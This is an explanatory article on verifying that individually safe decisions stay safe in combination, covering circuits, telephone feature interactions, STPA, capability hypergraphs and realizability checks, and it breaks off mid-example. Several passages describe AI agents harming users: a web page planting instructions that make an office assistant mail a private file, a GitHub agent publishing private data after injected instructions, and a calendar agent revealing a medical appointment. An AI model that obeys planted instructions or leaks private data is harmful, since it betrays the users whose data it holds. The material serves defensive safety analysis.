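# How to verify that individually safe decisions remain safe when combined

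## Why parts that pass alone can fail together

Compositional safety concerns whether things that are each safe alone stay safe when they operate together. Often they don't, even when each one works as designed and was tested honestly. The question arises wherever people approve items one at a time, as when an electrician connects a machine, an administrator grants a permission, a software team merges a component, or a company gives an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as e-mail and file access) one more tool.

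Suppose two machines share a circuit rated at 100 amperes. An inspector tests each machine with the other off, reads 60 amperes, and approves it. Both readings are correct, but when both machines run at once, the circuit carries 120 amperes, which trips a working breaker.

A decision is anything people approve as a unit, such as an action, a permission, a configuration change or a component. The inspector made two decisions. A constraint is a condition the outcome has to meet, here a total of at most 100 amperes. A safety property is a statement that some specified bad thing never happens, here that the wire never carries more than its rating. In a separate check, someone approves one decision or tests one constraint without considering the others. In a joint check, someone tests several of them together, as they will hold in use, which for the circuit means running both machines and reading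 the meter. A compositional failure is a violation that appears in the combination but in none of the smaller subsets tested.

### When approval one by one is exact

Suppose there are n decisions, and let x₁, ..., xₙ stand for what each one permits: a current, say, or a permission that is on or off. An outcome is the whole list, and S is the set of safe outcomes. A separate check of decision i depends on xᵢ and nothing else, so it amounts to a set Aᵢ of values that pass. All n checks together let through exactly the lists in which every xᵢ lies in its own Aᵢ. That is the product set A₁ × ... × Aₙ, and it is a product however careful the individual tests are. So approving decisions one by one gives the right answer on every outcome only when the safe set is itself a product of separate safe sets:

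S = S₁ × ... × Sₙ

If a set of safe outcomes is a product, exchanging one entry between any two of them gives two outcomes that are also safe. The circuit fails this test because (60, 0) and (0, 60) are safe, but exchanging their second entries gives (60, 60), which is not. No pair of separate checks can be exact here, however accurately each current is measured.

The remaining option is to approximate S by a product, either one that contains S or one that fits inside it. Malkis, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006), in *Thread-Modular Verification and Cartesian Abstraction*, study the smallest product that contains a given set. To build it, one lists the values that each entry takes in the set and allows every combination. For the circuit, this lets each machine draw anything from 0 to 100 amperes, which is in effect what the inspector did. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2022), in *Compositional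 Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, split a constraint that couples several subsystems into one set per subsystem, choosing the sets so that their product has the largest volume that fits within the original constraint. For the circuit, the same idea gives each machine a cap of 50 amperes.

The price of each is easy to work out. On a plot of the two currents, the safe region is a triangle with area 5,000. The outer square has area 10,000, so half of what it admits is unsafe. The inner square has area 2,500 and turns away half of the safe combinations, among them a perfectly harmless 60 and 30. (Equal caps waste a larger share as more users divide the limit.)

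People accept these errors because joint checks take so much computation. Malkis and colleagues studied programs whose threads run concurrently and share some variables. Leaving the shared variables aside, ten threads with 100 states each have 100¹⁰ joint states, while ten separate lists hold 1,000 entries in all. Their separate method runs in time polynomial in the number of threads, but it can only prove an error unreachable or give an inconclusive result. Its product contains every state the program can reach, and possibly others, so rounding outward can cause false alarms but cannot miss an error. The inspector's product contained the safe states instead, so rounding it outward could let unsafe combinations pass.

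### Checking constraints one by one

The rules can still be tested separately, provided each test covers the complete outcome. Suppose an outcome must satisfy m constraints, and let Cⱼ be the set of outcomes that satisfy constraint j. The safe set is then S = C₁ ∩ ... ∩ Cₘ. If each constraint has its own filter, each filter checks the complete outcome, and only outcomes that pass every filter are accepted, then the accepted set is exactly S. The filters can run on different computers and in any order. For example, one can add up the current while another reads the room temperature.

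A filter can make mistakes when it receives only part of the outcome. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send e-mail. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the e-mail to the colleagues reveals the reason. Each tool call is ordinary. A filter that receives only the outgoing e-mail must rely on the wording to detect private details. If each detail has a label that records who may know it, the filter can compare the label with the list of recipients.

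Testers can also miss a failure when they judge each decision with the others held at a default. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, study updates to an agent's harness, which is the memory, prompts, skills and tools around the language model. In their example, members of an authorized group may use the stored bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group and another adds an account to memory. Bob can reach that account only when both updates are present, so a tester who tries each update separately against the old version won't find the problem. Zhang and colleagues found 43 pairs of updates that broke a safety rule only when combined.

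Tests against a default can also reject parts that are safe together. A pump that overheats without its fan fails any test with the fan off, although the two are safe together. A safe combination therefore doesn't always guarantee safe parts. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that it does for skills, add-on packages of abilities for AI agents, where the danger lies in the order in which an agent uses its abilities. Two skills with two abilities each allow four sequences apiece, while the combination allows 64, only eight of which were covered by the separate tests. Because the 64 include those eight, both skills are safe if the combination is. The proof applies only when combining parts adds possibilities and removes none, whereas adding the fan removes the possibility that the pump runs without it and overheats.

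The remaining source of error is that many robot safety filters alter a proposed command until it complies, and a change that satisfies one constraint can violate another. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) tested this on a simulated vehicle in a map with nine constraints, using four goals and 100 random runs per goal. A filter that enforced only the tightest constraint at each moment produced violations and jerky control, while one that simultaneously enforced the tightest constraint and all those nearly as tight produced no violations.

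Their work also shows that merging constraints into a single score can introduce an approximation error that running them side by side does not. The exact score is the smallest of the safety margins. An earlier method replaces it with a smooth approximation that is easier to compute with. Where k constraints are equally tight, the approximation is below the true minimum by at least (ln k)/ρ, where ρ sets how sharp the approximation is. Midway between two obstacles, k is 2, and if the true margin there is smaller than (ln 2)/ρ, the filter errs on the safe side by treating an open gap as closed. In 1,050 runs under that threshold, the vehicle never got through, though a path that met every constraint existed.

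### Four kinds of failure

Combinations go wrong in four main ways.

- The total exceeds a shared limit: two machines draw 60 amperes each from a circuit rated at 100.
- Several harmless abilities jointly enable a harm: a clerk who may both register suppliers and approve payments can pay a supplier that does not exist.
- Constraints conflict: a robot must back away from a worker on its left and from another on its right, in an aisle too narrow for both.
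- Small risks accumulate: a hundred independent changes, each with a 1 percent chance of causing an outage, cause at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 percent.

Overloads and harms from joint abilities call for different checks. An overload builds up gradually, so anyone who measures the total can see it coming. A harm from joint abilities gives no such warning, because it is absent until the last ability is added. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. It also proves that three capabilities are enough for an example, in which the forbidden one requires both of the others. A diagram whose arrows each run from one capability to another can't show that both are required, so the model has to record whole combinations.

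In a conflict, each filter correctly rejects the actions that break its own rule, and together the filters reject every action. In an office, this stalls a request. A moving robot has no neutral option to fall back on, which is why Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, treat conflicts as a safety problem in their own right. In their simulated warehouse, robots broke a safety distance in 20 to 70 percent of episodes, depending on the scenario, and each time a conflict had come first. They also prove that three robots can be in a state where a collision is unavoidable even though every pair passes its own test. Checking every pair is better than checking each robot alone, but it still doesn't test the whole group together.

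A joint test can also miss accumulated risk. If the hundred changes are run together once, there is a 37 percent chance that nothing fails.

### An office assistant with three permissions

The circuit example illustrates a shared limit well but joint abilities poorly. A better example of joint abilities is an office AI assistant that may hold three permissions: to read private files, to read outside web pages, and to send messages out. The safety property is that no outsider can make the assistant hand over a private file.

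Any two of the permissions are safe by this standard. An assistant that reads files and web pages may come across planted instructions, but it can't send anything. One that reads web pages and sends messages has nothing private to send. One that reads files and sends messages never sees an outsider's text. With all three permissions, the assistant can open a web page that carries an instruction to find a certain file and mail it to a stranger. Doshi and colleagues cite a similar real case on the code-hosting site GitHub, where injected instructions caused an agent to read private repository data and publish it in a public commit or pull request.

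Of the eight possible sets of permissions, then, seven are safe. These seven do not form a product, meaning that separate rules for each permission cannot allow exactly those seven. An administrator who insists on separate approval must either approve each permission on its own merits, which also allows the unsafe eighth set, or permanently refuse one permission to everybody, which leaves four sets and rules out three safe ones.

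The argument depends on assumptions that a real deployment might not meet. One is that no outsider wrote any of the private files, which an archive of incoming mail would violate. Another is that fetching a web page sends no information out, but a web address can easily carry data. The argument also depends on the safety property. If the property is that no private detail ever reaches the wrong reader, files and outgoing messages are already an unsafe pair. The calendar agent leaked even though it had no web access and there was no attacker.

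### Where the problem was first studied

Telephone companies ran into this problem early. Computer-controlled switches made optional features possible in the 1960s, and customers could then subscribe to any combination of them (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). The survey *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) reports that developers usually built and tested each feature in isolation. Call waiting and call forwarding each work alone, but when a subscriber has both and a call arrives while she is on the phone, only one of them can handle it. Worse cases involve several people. For example, A blocks calls from her own line to C, and B forwards his calls to C when he is busy. If A dials B while he is busy, either the call reaches a number A has blocked or B's forwarding fails.

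Researchers have held workshops on such clashes since 1992. Formally, two features interact if F₁ alone satisfies property φ₁ and F₂ alone satisfies φ₂, but their combination does not satisfy both. Zave objects that much of this literature treats every interaction as a fault. For example, two features together can let a doctor phone a patient from home while showing his work number, then route the patient's return call to wherever he is. Neither feature does this alone. A joint check therefore has to test for a specified bad outcome, since a change in behavior may be what the customer wanted.

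Nearly all the methods that Calder and colleagues reviewed for answering the formal question ran into an explosion in the number of states, and only a few could check every behavior. Many teams came to run a quick filter first, to discard combinations unlikely to interact before starting the more computationally demanding analysis.

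## Finding which decisions can interact

An office's 30 possible permissions form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, and more than a billion sets in all. Nobody can test every set, and most would be harmless. It is easier to write down what must never happen to the whole system, then work backwards to find which decisions could jointly cause it.

### Working backwards from a loss

Engineers in fields such as aviation and autonomous vehicles use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in a 2018 handbook. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works properly, because a person or machine can give an order that is wrong in the circumstances. Those circumstances include what the other parts are doing, so the method suits failures that come from combinations.

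Doshi and colleagues adapt it to AI agents that use tools, with the calendar agent that leaked a medical appointment as their example. They ask who has a stake in the agent and what each of these people values, and they turn each value around into a loss. The user values privacy and could lose it. The other people at a meeting value timely notice and could hear of a change too late. The team then looks for behaviors that could cause each loss and writes requirements against the ones worth preventing. This is a shortened STPA, without a control structure or a list of unsafe control actions. The calendar agent is simple enough to show the full method:

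1. **Losses.** Colleagues learn about the user's medical treatment. An attendee misses a meeting because nobody told her it had moved.
2. **Hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Here, one hazard is an outgoing message that contains something its recipient may not know. Another is a calendar with a new time that an attendee hasn't received. Designers can't stop colleagues from gossiping, but they can control both of these states.
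3. **Control structure.** Analysts draw who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The user instructs the agent. The agent tells the calendar to list or change events and tells the mail service to send messages. The calendar returns events with their full titles.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each order in the drawing, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The agent might move a meeting and send no e-mail. It might send a private title to an outsider, write to attendees before the calendar has accepted the new time, or stop after writing to three people out of five.
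5. **Causal scenarios.** Analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. To find the conflict, the agent listed the day's events, so the title of the medical appointment is in the text it works from when it writes the e-mail. Nothing in that text records who may know the title.

The interactions appear in the fourth step, because every unsafe control action consists of a command and a context, and the context often involves other commands. For example, sending an e-mail is dangerous after the agent has listed a private event, so the tools for those two actions, out of the agent's three, are a pair to check together.

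Doshi and colleagues end up with two requirements. Notifications may contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user has authorized it. The agent must also promptly tell all other attendees about every change. They then make both requirements precise enough for a computer to check. Under the first, no e-mail may include data private to someone other than its recipient, and anything the agent derives from private data is at least as private as the original. Under the second, one e-mail to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

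They modeled the tools and these rules in Alloy, a language whose analyzer tries every sequence of steps up to a chosen size. The analyzer quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. It also found that an agent following the rules could still reschedule an event and notify people, which matters because an agent that can do nothing would also pass the leak test. Both results concern a small model of the tools, and the team has not yet measured how many risky interactions the process catches in real workflows.

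### What a wrong drawing hides

Analysts ask their questions only about arrows in the control structure, so they don't examine any arrow that is missing. Suppose the calendar service automatically e-mails an event's description to all attendees when the event changes. The drawing above shows mail leaving only when the agent sends it. Private descriptions would still go out even if the analysts answered every question correctly and the designers filtered every call to the mail tool.

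A missing arrow in the other direction can be just as bad. If strangers can send the user invitations, they can put text into the calendar, and the agent will read it. A drawing that shows all instructions coming from the user leaves out this attack.

STPA has no internal test that would expose either omission, so analysts have to compare the drawing with records of what the system sends and receives, and redraw it whenever someone adds a tool. Analysts who skip the drawing, as Doshi and colleagues do, can still miss dangerous behaviors, because the search then depends on what they happen to think of. They also have no list of orders to work through, so they can't tell when they have finished.

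### Rules that need several inputs

STPA identifies dangerous combinations one scenario at a time. In a large system, these scenarios can chain together, as when two tools provide an ability that becomes dangerous with a third tool. In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (March 2026), Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ offers a way to follow such chains.

The model consists of capabilities and rules. Each rule has a set of inputs and one output, and it fires only when all its inputs are present. A diagram of these rules is a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from a set of points instead of just one. If either of two capabilities is enough to produce an output, the modeler writes a separate rule for each. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) adds rules that fire when any k of their n inputs are present. If any two of five managers can release a payment, one such rule replaces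 ten ordinary ones.

The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules repeatedly. The modeler marks some capabilities as forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

A simple algorithm computes the closure. It gives each rule a counter equal to its number of inputs and puts the starting capabilities on a to-do list. It then takes a capability off the list and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires, and its output joins the list unless it has been there before. The algorithm repeats these steps until the list is empty. Each capability joins the list at most once, and each counter drops at most k times, where k is the largest number of inputs in any rule. With n capabilities and m rules, the work therefore grows at most in proportion to n + mk, written O(n + mk).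 For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four inputs each, that is around 21,000 steps.

The office assistant from the previous section had three permissions, to read private files, read web pages and send messages. Three rules describe how an outsider could exploit them:

- Rule 1: web pages → planted text (an outsider's instructions reach the assistant)
- Rule 2: private files + planted text → chosen file (the assistant has opened a file that the outsider picked)
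- Rule 3: chosen file + sending → leak (forbidden)

Starting with all three permissions, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Capability taken off the list | Counters of rules 1, 2, 3 | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 2, 2 | private files, web pages, sending |
| private files | 1, 1, 2 | |
| web pages | 0, 1, 2 | planted text |
| sending | 0, 1, 1 | |
| planted text | 0, 0, 1 | chosen file |
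| chosen file | 0, 0, 0 | leak |
| leak | 0, 0, 0 | |

The closure contains the leak, so the three permissions are unsafe together. Without permission to send, the algorithm reaches the chosen file and stops. Without access to web pages, or without access to private files, it stops earlier. The three permissions are therefore a minimal unsafe set, meaning that removing any one of them makes the set safe.

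Access to private files, exposure to planted text and the ability to send messages form another minimal unsafe set. This set covers an assistant that reads incoming mail but has no web access, a case that a list of permissions alone would miss.

### Why two safe sets can have an unsafe union

Suppose the only rule produces a forbidden capability f from capabilities u₁ and u₂. The closure of {u₁} is {u₁}, because the rule also needs u₂, and likewise for {u₂}. Both sets are therefore safe. Their union contains both inputs, so its closure includes f and the union is unsafe.

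This can't happen if every rule has a single input. Take any capability v in cl(A ∪ B). Either v was there at the start or a rule produced it from one other capability. That capability was there at the start or came from one other, and so on. The chain leads back to a single starting capability, which belongs to A or to B. If it belongs to A, then A can reach v without any help from B, and the same holds the other way around. So

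cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

and if neither A nor B reaches anything forbidden, their union doesn't either. When rules have several inputs, the path back from v can branch, with one branch ending in A and another in B. (The proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* states the equation only for closures that don't overlap, but the argument doesn't need that condition.)

Spera describes the unsafe-union result as the first formal proof for systems of capabilities, but the underlying mathematics is much older. Each rule is a Horn clause, a kind of if-then statement that logicians had studied thoroughly by the 1970s. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) proves that the model is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, a database query language. Users can therefore use database techniques to update a result without starting over. When someone adds a tool that introduces a new rule, the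 program first checks whether all the rule's inputs are already reachable. If any input is missing, the closure stays the same. Otherwise, the program adds the rule's output and continues from there.

### How often tools depend on each other jointly

To see whether rules with several inputs matter in practice, Spera examined 900 task records from two public collections, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. ToolBench holds recordings of language models that call online services, and TaskBench breaks tasks down into the tools they require. Spera extracted the dependencies in each record and found that 383 records (42.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39.4 to 45.8 percent) had at least one step that needed several earlier results at once. The share was about 47 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench.

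The paper gives no method for selecting the 900 records, although ToolBench's multi-tool portion alone has more than 12,000. Both samples consist of tasks that use several tools, so the 42.6 percent figure doesn't apply to agents in general. More importantly, most joint dependencies have nothing to do with danger. In Spera's example, a Paris itinerary requires both a flight and a hotel. The figure is evidence that single-input rules describe tool use badly, but it doesn't estimate how often safe tools combine to do harm.

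Spera also compared how often three planners started a step before all its inputs were ready, using the 383 records with joint dependencies. On recordings where the tools responded at different times, a fixed workflow made this error in 38.2 percent of cases and a planner with single-input rules in 21.4 percent. The hypergraph planner made none, but this was guaranteed because the hypergraph defined which steps counted as errors. Spera also reports that closure reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.36, but the reported averages, 4.73 and 4.17, have a ratio of 1.13.

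*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) applies the method to customer service and projects a net gain of $20.7 million a year for a large telephone company. Spera labels this figure a projection, and it is not based on measurements from a working system. Spera also has a commercial interest in the method and discloses a provisional patent on it.

### Three theorems that fail

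The closure algorithm and the unsafe-union theorem hold up. Three other results in *Safety is Non-Compositional* don't, and its second version still contains them.

One is that closure gain, the number of capabilities a set adds to the closure, is submodular, which means that having more capabilities never increases what a new one adds. In the example with u₁, u₂ and f, starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability alone, but together they add three. So u₂ adds one when it comes first and two when it comes after u₁, which contradicts the theorem. The theorem does hold when all rules have a single input, but then safe sets can't have an unsafe union.

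The paper uses this theorem to guarantee that a greedy search, which always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible total. Suppose capabilities a and b jointly unlock 100 others, while c and d unlock one each. If the search can pick two capabilities, it picks c and d, for a total gain of 4, while the best choice, a and b, gains 102. A security reviewer who ranked requests by what each one unlocks on its own would also rank a and b last. The customer-service paper repeats the theorem and uses it to choose which offers to show customers.

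Deciding whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set takes at most |B| + 1 closure computations, contrary to the paper's claim that the problem is coNP-complete. That claim would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. The first computation, cl(B), checks that B is unsafe, and the others check that removing any single member leaves a safe set. Smaller subsets need no testing because each lies inside one of the sets already tested, and removing capabilities never extends what a set can reach. For the office assistant's three permissions, this takes four computations.

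If the claim were true, this short procedure would prove that P = NP, settling the best-known open question in computer science. The mistake comes from the problem Spera's proof starts with, which is to decide, given a collection of groups, whether a particular set has a member in every group and would miss some group if any one member were removed. Spera treats this problem as coNP-complete, but one can check it just as quickly by removing one member at a time. The Datalog paper repeats the claim.

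According to the paper's third result, every safe first step toward a new capability is on the near-miss frontier, the list of capabilities that would each supply the only missing input of some rule. An office assistant that can only read private files is a counterexample. Rule 1 lacks only web pages and rule 2 lacks only planted text, so both of these are on the frontier. Permission to send messages is also a safe first step, but it is not on the frontier because rule 3 lacks two inputs, the chosen file and sending.

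This gap matters when one update grants several permissions. A reviewer who checks a list of near misses before the update might not find the dangerous permissions, because the harmful rule still lacks two inputs. The reviewer can check reliably by computing the closure of everything the assistant will hold after the update.

### One set is easy to check, but the full list can be enormous

Computing every minimal unsafe set is the slow task, since there can be exponentially many. For example, an attack might have 20 stages, each of which an attacker can complete with either of two permissions. Modeling it takes 40 single-input rules, two per stage, and one final rule that needs all 20 stages. A minimal unsafe set of permissions contains exactly one permission for each stage, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such sets. With 30 stages there are more than a billion. But a single closure computation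 on the 20-stage system needs at most 60 counter changes, because the rules have only 60 inputs in total.

Spera proposes computing the list in advance and comparing each new group of agents with it. This works when the list is short, but in the 20-stage example it would replace 60 counter changes with a search through a million sets.

An administrator who learns that a proposed set of permissions is unsafe can usually see what to reconsider from one minimal unsafe set, without the full list. They can find one by removing each permission in turn and putting it back only if the remaining set is safe without it. This takes one closure computation per permission, and the permissions left at the end form a minimal unsafe set. Revoking one of them breaks that combination, but other unsafe combinations may remain, so the administrator has to compute the closure again.

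An incomplete list is worse than none, as Spera's telephone company example shows. It has 12 capabilities, two of them forbidden, and six rules. Three of the rules are enough to cause trouble:

- Classifying a customer's request gives access to billing records.
- Classifying the request and looking up the customer together give access to payment records.
- Billing and payment records together allow a bulk export of account data, which is forbidden.

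The billing, service and payment agents can each classify requests and look up customers. By the paper's rules, these two capabilities let an agent reach the bulk export alone, but the paper calls all three agents safe. The paper lists two minimal unsafe sets, but its rules produce five. One of the three missing sets consists of exactly these two capabilities.

The proposed safety check compares an agent's starting capabilities with the short list but never computes their closure. In the paper's worked session, an agent with those two capabilities passes the check, even though the same line of the trace shows that it can reach both billing and payment records. Either the rules are too pessimistic or the deployment is unsafe from the start. Running the closure algorithm by hand would have revealed this problem within minutes.

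### Harms that no rule describes

Some interactions fit the model badly or not at all. It does no arithmetic, so someone has to add up the machines' loads and write a rule for each combination that would overload a circuit. It also doesn't track order, so it can't require a notification directly after each calendar change. Finally, capabilities in the model are never lost, so adding one can't make an unsafe set safe. This assumption fails for a pump that needs a fan, or an assistant that must ask its user before it sends anything. Modelers can get around this by treating the absence of a safeguard as a capability. They would replace "sending" in rule 3 with "sending without confirmation", which an assistant with a working confirmation step doesn't have.

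Rules can also be too coarse. If a rule treated every combination of listing events and sending e-mail as a privacy leak, no calendar agent could pass, although most of the e-mails these agents send are harmless. Closure includes everything that could happen under the rules, however unlikely. When it flags a combination that people need as unsafe, they can write more detailed rules, for example by separating private events from public ones.

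The biggest weakness is that somebody has to write the rules. STPA can help, since each of its causal scenarios amounts to a rule whose inputs are the conditions for the harm. But any arrow missing from the control structure is then also missing from the hypergraph.

Another option is to learn rules from records of past sessions. *Safety is Non-Compositional* gives a formula for how many sessions are enough and calculates about 6,600 for a system with 12 capabilities. The formula actually gives about 415,000. It contains the term 12⁴, which is 20,736, but the calculation uses 288 instead. *Safety as Computation* (2026) also extracts rules from data and proves a limit on the chance of keeping a false one. For safety, missing a true rule is more dangerous than keeping a false one, and a program can't learn from records that two tools cause a leak until they have already caused one.

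The office assistant's three rules have such a gap, because they ignore data sent out in a web address. The missing rule is:

- Rule 4: chosen file + web pages → leak

With this rule, the algorithm finds that access to private files and web pages is enough for a leak, even without permission to send messages. Without it, the algorithm reports that the same two permissions are safe, and its output doesn't show that a rule is missing. Monitors that apply such rules while an agent runs, like the one in *Unsafe Only in Combination*, would also let the leak through if they lacked this rule.

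## Checking that all constraints can be met at once

After analysts identify the harms to prevent, they write constraints against them, usually one at a time. Two sensible constraints can contradict each other. Engineers can find these conflicts before anyone builds the system, but a common way of checking misses many of them.

A set of constraints is consistent if at least one situation satisfies all of them. It is realizable if some implementation can satisfy them for every input the environment may send. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a component that receives a whole number and must output a whole number half as large. This requirement is consistent, because an input of 2 and an output of 1 satisfy it, but it isn't realizable, because no whole number is half of 3.

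Let i be an input, o an output, and G(i, o) the statement that all constraints hold. Then:

- Consistent: there are some i and o for which G(i, o) is true.
- Realizable: for every allowed i, there is an o for which G(i, o) is true.

The word "allowed" matters. If the rest of the system only ever sends even numbers, the same component becomes realizable.

These formulas cover a single step. When a system keeps running, a response that obeys every constraint now can leave it with no permitted response later. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) therefore defines a viable state as one where, for every allowed input, some next state obeys the constraints and is itself viable. The constraints are realizable if at least one permitted starting state is viable. One of the paper's examples is a counter that may start at any number from zero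 up, must fall by 1 at each step, and may never go below zero. If it starts at 1,000, it can run for 1,000 steps before it gets stuck. It gets stuck eventually from any starting number, but a test of any fixed length would pass it because it can start high enough to outlast the test.

### A microwave oven that nobody could build

Gacek and colleagues learned how much this check matters from a graduate class. Six teams of four students specified the software for a simple microwave oven, with one component for the heating and another for the display. Each team wrote requirements for the components and used them to prove that the whole oven met three safety requirements. All six teams completed the proof, but only one team's component requirements could be implemented.

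One team's requirements for the display included these two:

- While the oven is cooking, the number of seconds left decreases.
- While the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a button, the number of seconds left stays the same.

Suppose the display shows 30 seconds and nobody presses anything. The value it may show next depends on the state of the oven.

| Cooking? | Keypad enabled? | Permitted next value |
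|---|---|---|
| no | no | any |
| yes | no | 29 or less |
| no | yes | 30 |
| yes | yes | none |

The requirements passed the consistency check in the students' software because that check needs only one workable row. They fail a realizability check because of the last row.

The conflict also explains why the safety proofs succeeded. Contradictory requirements logically imply any statement, so when the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled, they imply both that it is safe and that it is unsafe. Engineers who prove a system safe from the requirements of its parts therefore need to know that those requirements are realizable.

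Gacek and colleagues built a checker that looks for a run that obeys every constraint for some number of steps and then reaches an allowed input for which the constraints permit no response. If no such run begins in a starting state, and every run of that length from any state can continue for one more step, the constraints are realizable. The team tested the checker on 20 component models from an aircraft, a drug pump and the students' ovens. It found 11 realizable and seven unrealizable, each in under two seconds, and timed out after 1,000 seconds on the other two. The team confirmed all 18 answers by hand or by building an implementation. The checker can raise false alarms because it also counts runs that got stuck through an avoidable bad choice earlier, but the team found none in these cases.

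### How engineers resolved the conflicts they found

Backes and colleagues checked the requirements for a simulated NASA transport aircraft with four redundant flight control computers. Each computer multiplies its commands to the control surfaces by a number called the gain. When some computers fail, the others raise their gain to compensate. Two of the requirements cover failures:

- If the system has permanently marked a command as failed, its gain is 0.
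- If the computer's data link to the other computers has failed, its gain is 1.

When both failures occur, the gain has to be 0 and 1 at once. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who translated them into logic had noticed this conflict. The realizability check found it and showed which combination of failures triggers it.

A checker can't determine which number is right, so the team asked the experts who had written the requirements. They settled on an order of precedence. A failed command gets a gain of 0, a failed link gives a gain of 1 only if the command hasn't failed, and the ordinary formula applies only if neither has failed. The ordinary formula also needs its restriction because, as first formalized, it applied at all times and always gave a gain of at least 1, which contradicted the rule for failed commands even when the link worked.

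Gacek and colleagues found another conflict in the same aircraft. The gain must be 1 if the data link has failed, and 0 if the link reports that the component computing the gain has failed. They concluded that the requirements lacked the assumption that a failed link sends no such reports. This assumption rules out the case where both conditions hold, whereas an order of precedence would specify what the computer does in that case. If a failed link can in fact send false reports, the conflict remains in flight.

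Sometimes the conflict comes from the translation into logic. In the drug pump, one requirement set the flow to zero in two of the pump's modes. Another capped the flow during a serious alarm at a small rate that keeps the vein open. A flow of zero satisfies both. But the formal version of the alarm rule set the flow equal to that rate, which is impossible in the two zero-flow modes. The ordinary consistency check also missed this conflict.

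A more recent case involves a robot that helps people get dressed. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) turned 146 English requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct formal ones. This took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, partly to clarify phrases such as "in a timely manner", which became 30 seconds in one requirement.

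The checker found that one requirement conflicted with two others. If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately. If the spoken command is incomplete, or background noise drowns it out, the robot must use more than one means of communication before it confirms. When a risky command comes in a noisy room, the robot cannot meet both requirements, because it cannot confirm immediately if it must first use more than one means of communication.

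The team proposed replacing immediate confirmation with a rule that the robot use several means of communication before confirming ambiguous or risky commands. They ran the check again but don't report the result. The change also weakens a safety requirement, because the old rule made the robot confirm risky commands, but a robot that never confirms anything would satisfy the new one. Other requirements derived from the same hazard cover validating commands before the robot carries them out, so they may still provide the protection, but a realizability check wouldn't detect its loss.

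The check had other gaps. The team ran it separately on each of six categories of requirements, so it could not find conflicts between categories, such as safety and communication. Several groups of requirements timed out, and others failed at the first moment because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. The checker also ignores probabilities, so it treats a requirement to do something more than 90 percent of the time as a requirement to always do it.

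### Finding the smallest conflict

When a checker rejects a hundred requirements, engineers need to know which few to reconsider. A minimal conflicting subset is an unrealizable set of requirements that becomes realizable after removing any one of them. It plays the same role for requirements as a minimal unsafe set does for permissions.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, use the example of an arbiter, a device that shares one resource between two processes. A signal from outside shows whether the resource is available. The arbiter has three requirements:

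- R1: If process 1 requests the resource, it eventually gets it.
- R2: If process 2 requests the resource, it eventually gets it.
- R3: The arbiter grants no access while the resource is unavailable.

These constraints are consistent, since the arbiter can meet them all if the resource is always available. They aren't realizable, because the resource might become unavailable right after a request and stay unavailable forever.

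Engineers can find a minimal conflicting subset with the same removal procedure used for minimal unsafe sets, putting a requirement back only if the rest are realizable without it.

| Removed | Left to test | Realizable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R2, R3 | no | R1 stays out |
| R2 | R3 | yes | R2 goes back |
| R3 | R2 | yes | R3 goes back |

The process ends with R2 and R3. Starting with R2 instead would have given R1 and R3, the only other minimal conflict. The procedure works because removing a requirement can't make a realizable set unrealizable, although removing an assumption can, since it allows more inputs. When no finite sequence of events can satisfy all the rules, the four algorithms in *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) extract a conflicting subset.

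Deleting R3 would resolve both conflicts, but it would be the worst repair because R3 stops the arbiter from granting access at the wrong time. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest two other repairs. Engineers can weaken R1 and R2 so that a process may be kept waiting while the resource is unavailable or the other process has it. Or they can assume that the resource always becomes available again. That assumption is enough only if the arbiter reads the availability signal before it decides. Otherwise the signal could turn off every time the arbiter grants access.

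### Braking between a car and a truck

A vehicle picks a new command from a continuous range many times a second, and whether its constraints can all be met at once depends on its position and speed. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s, 20 meters behind a car moving at 12 m/s and 8 meters ahead of a truck moving at 20 m/s.

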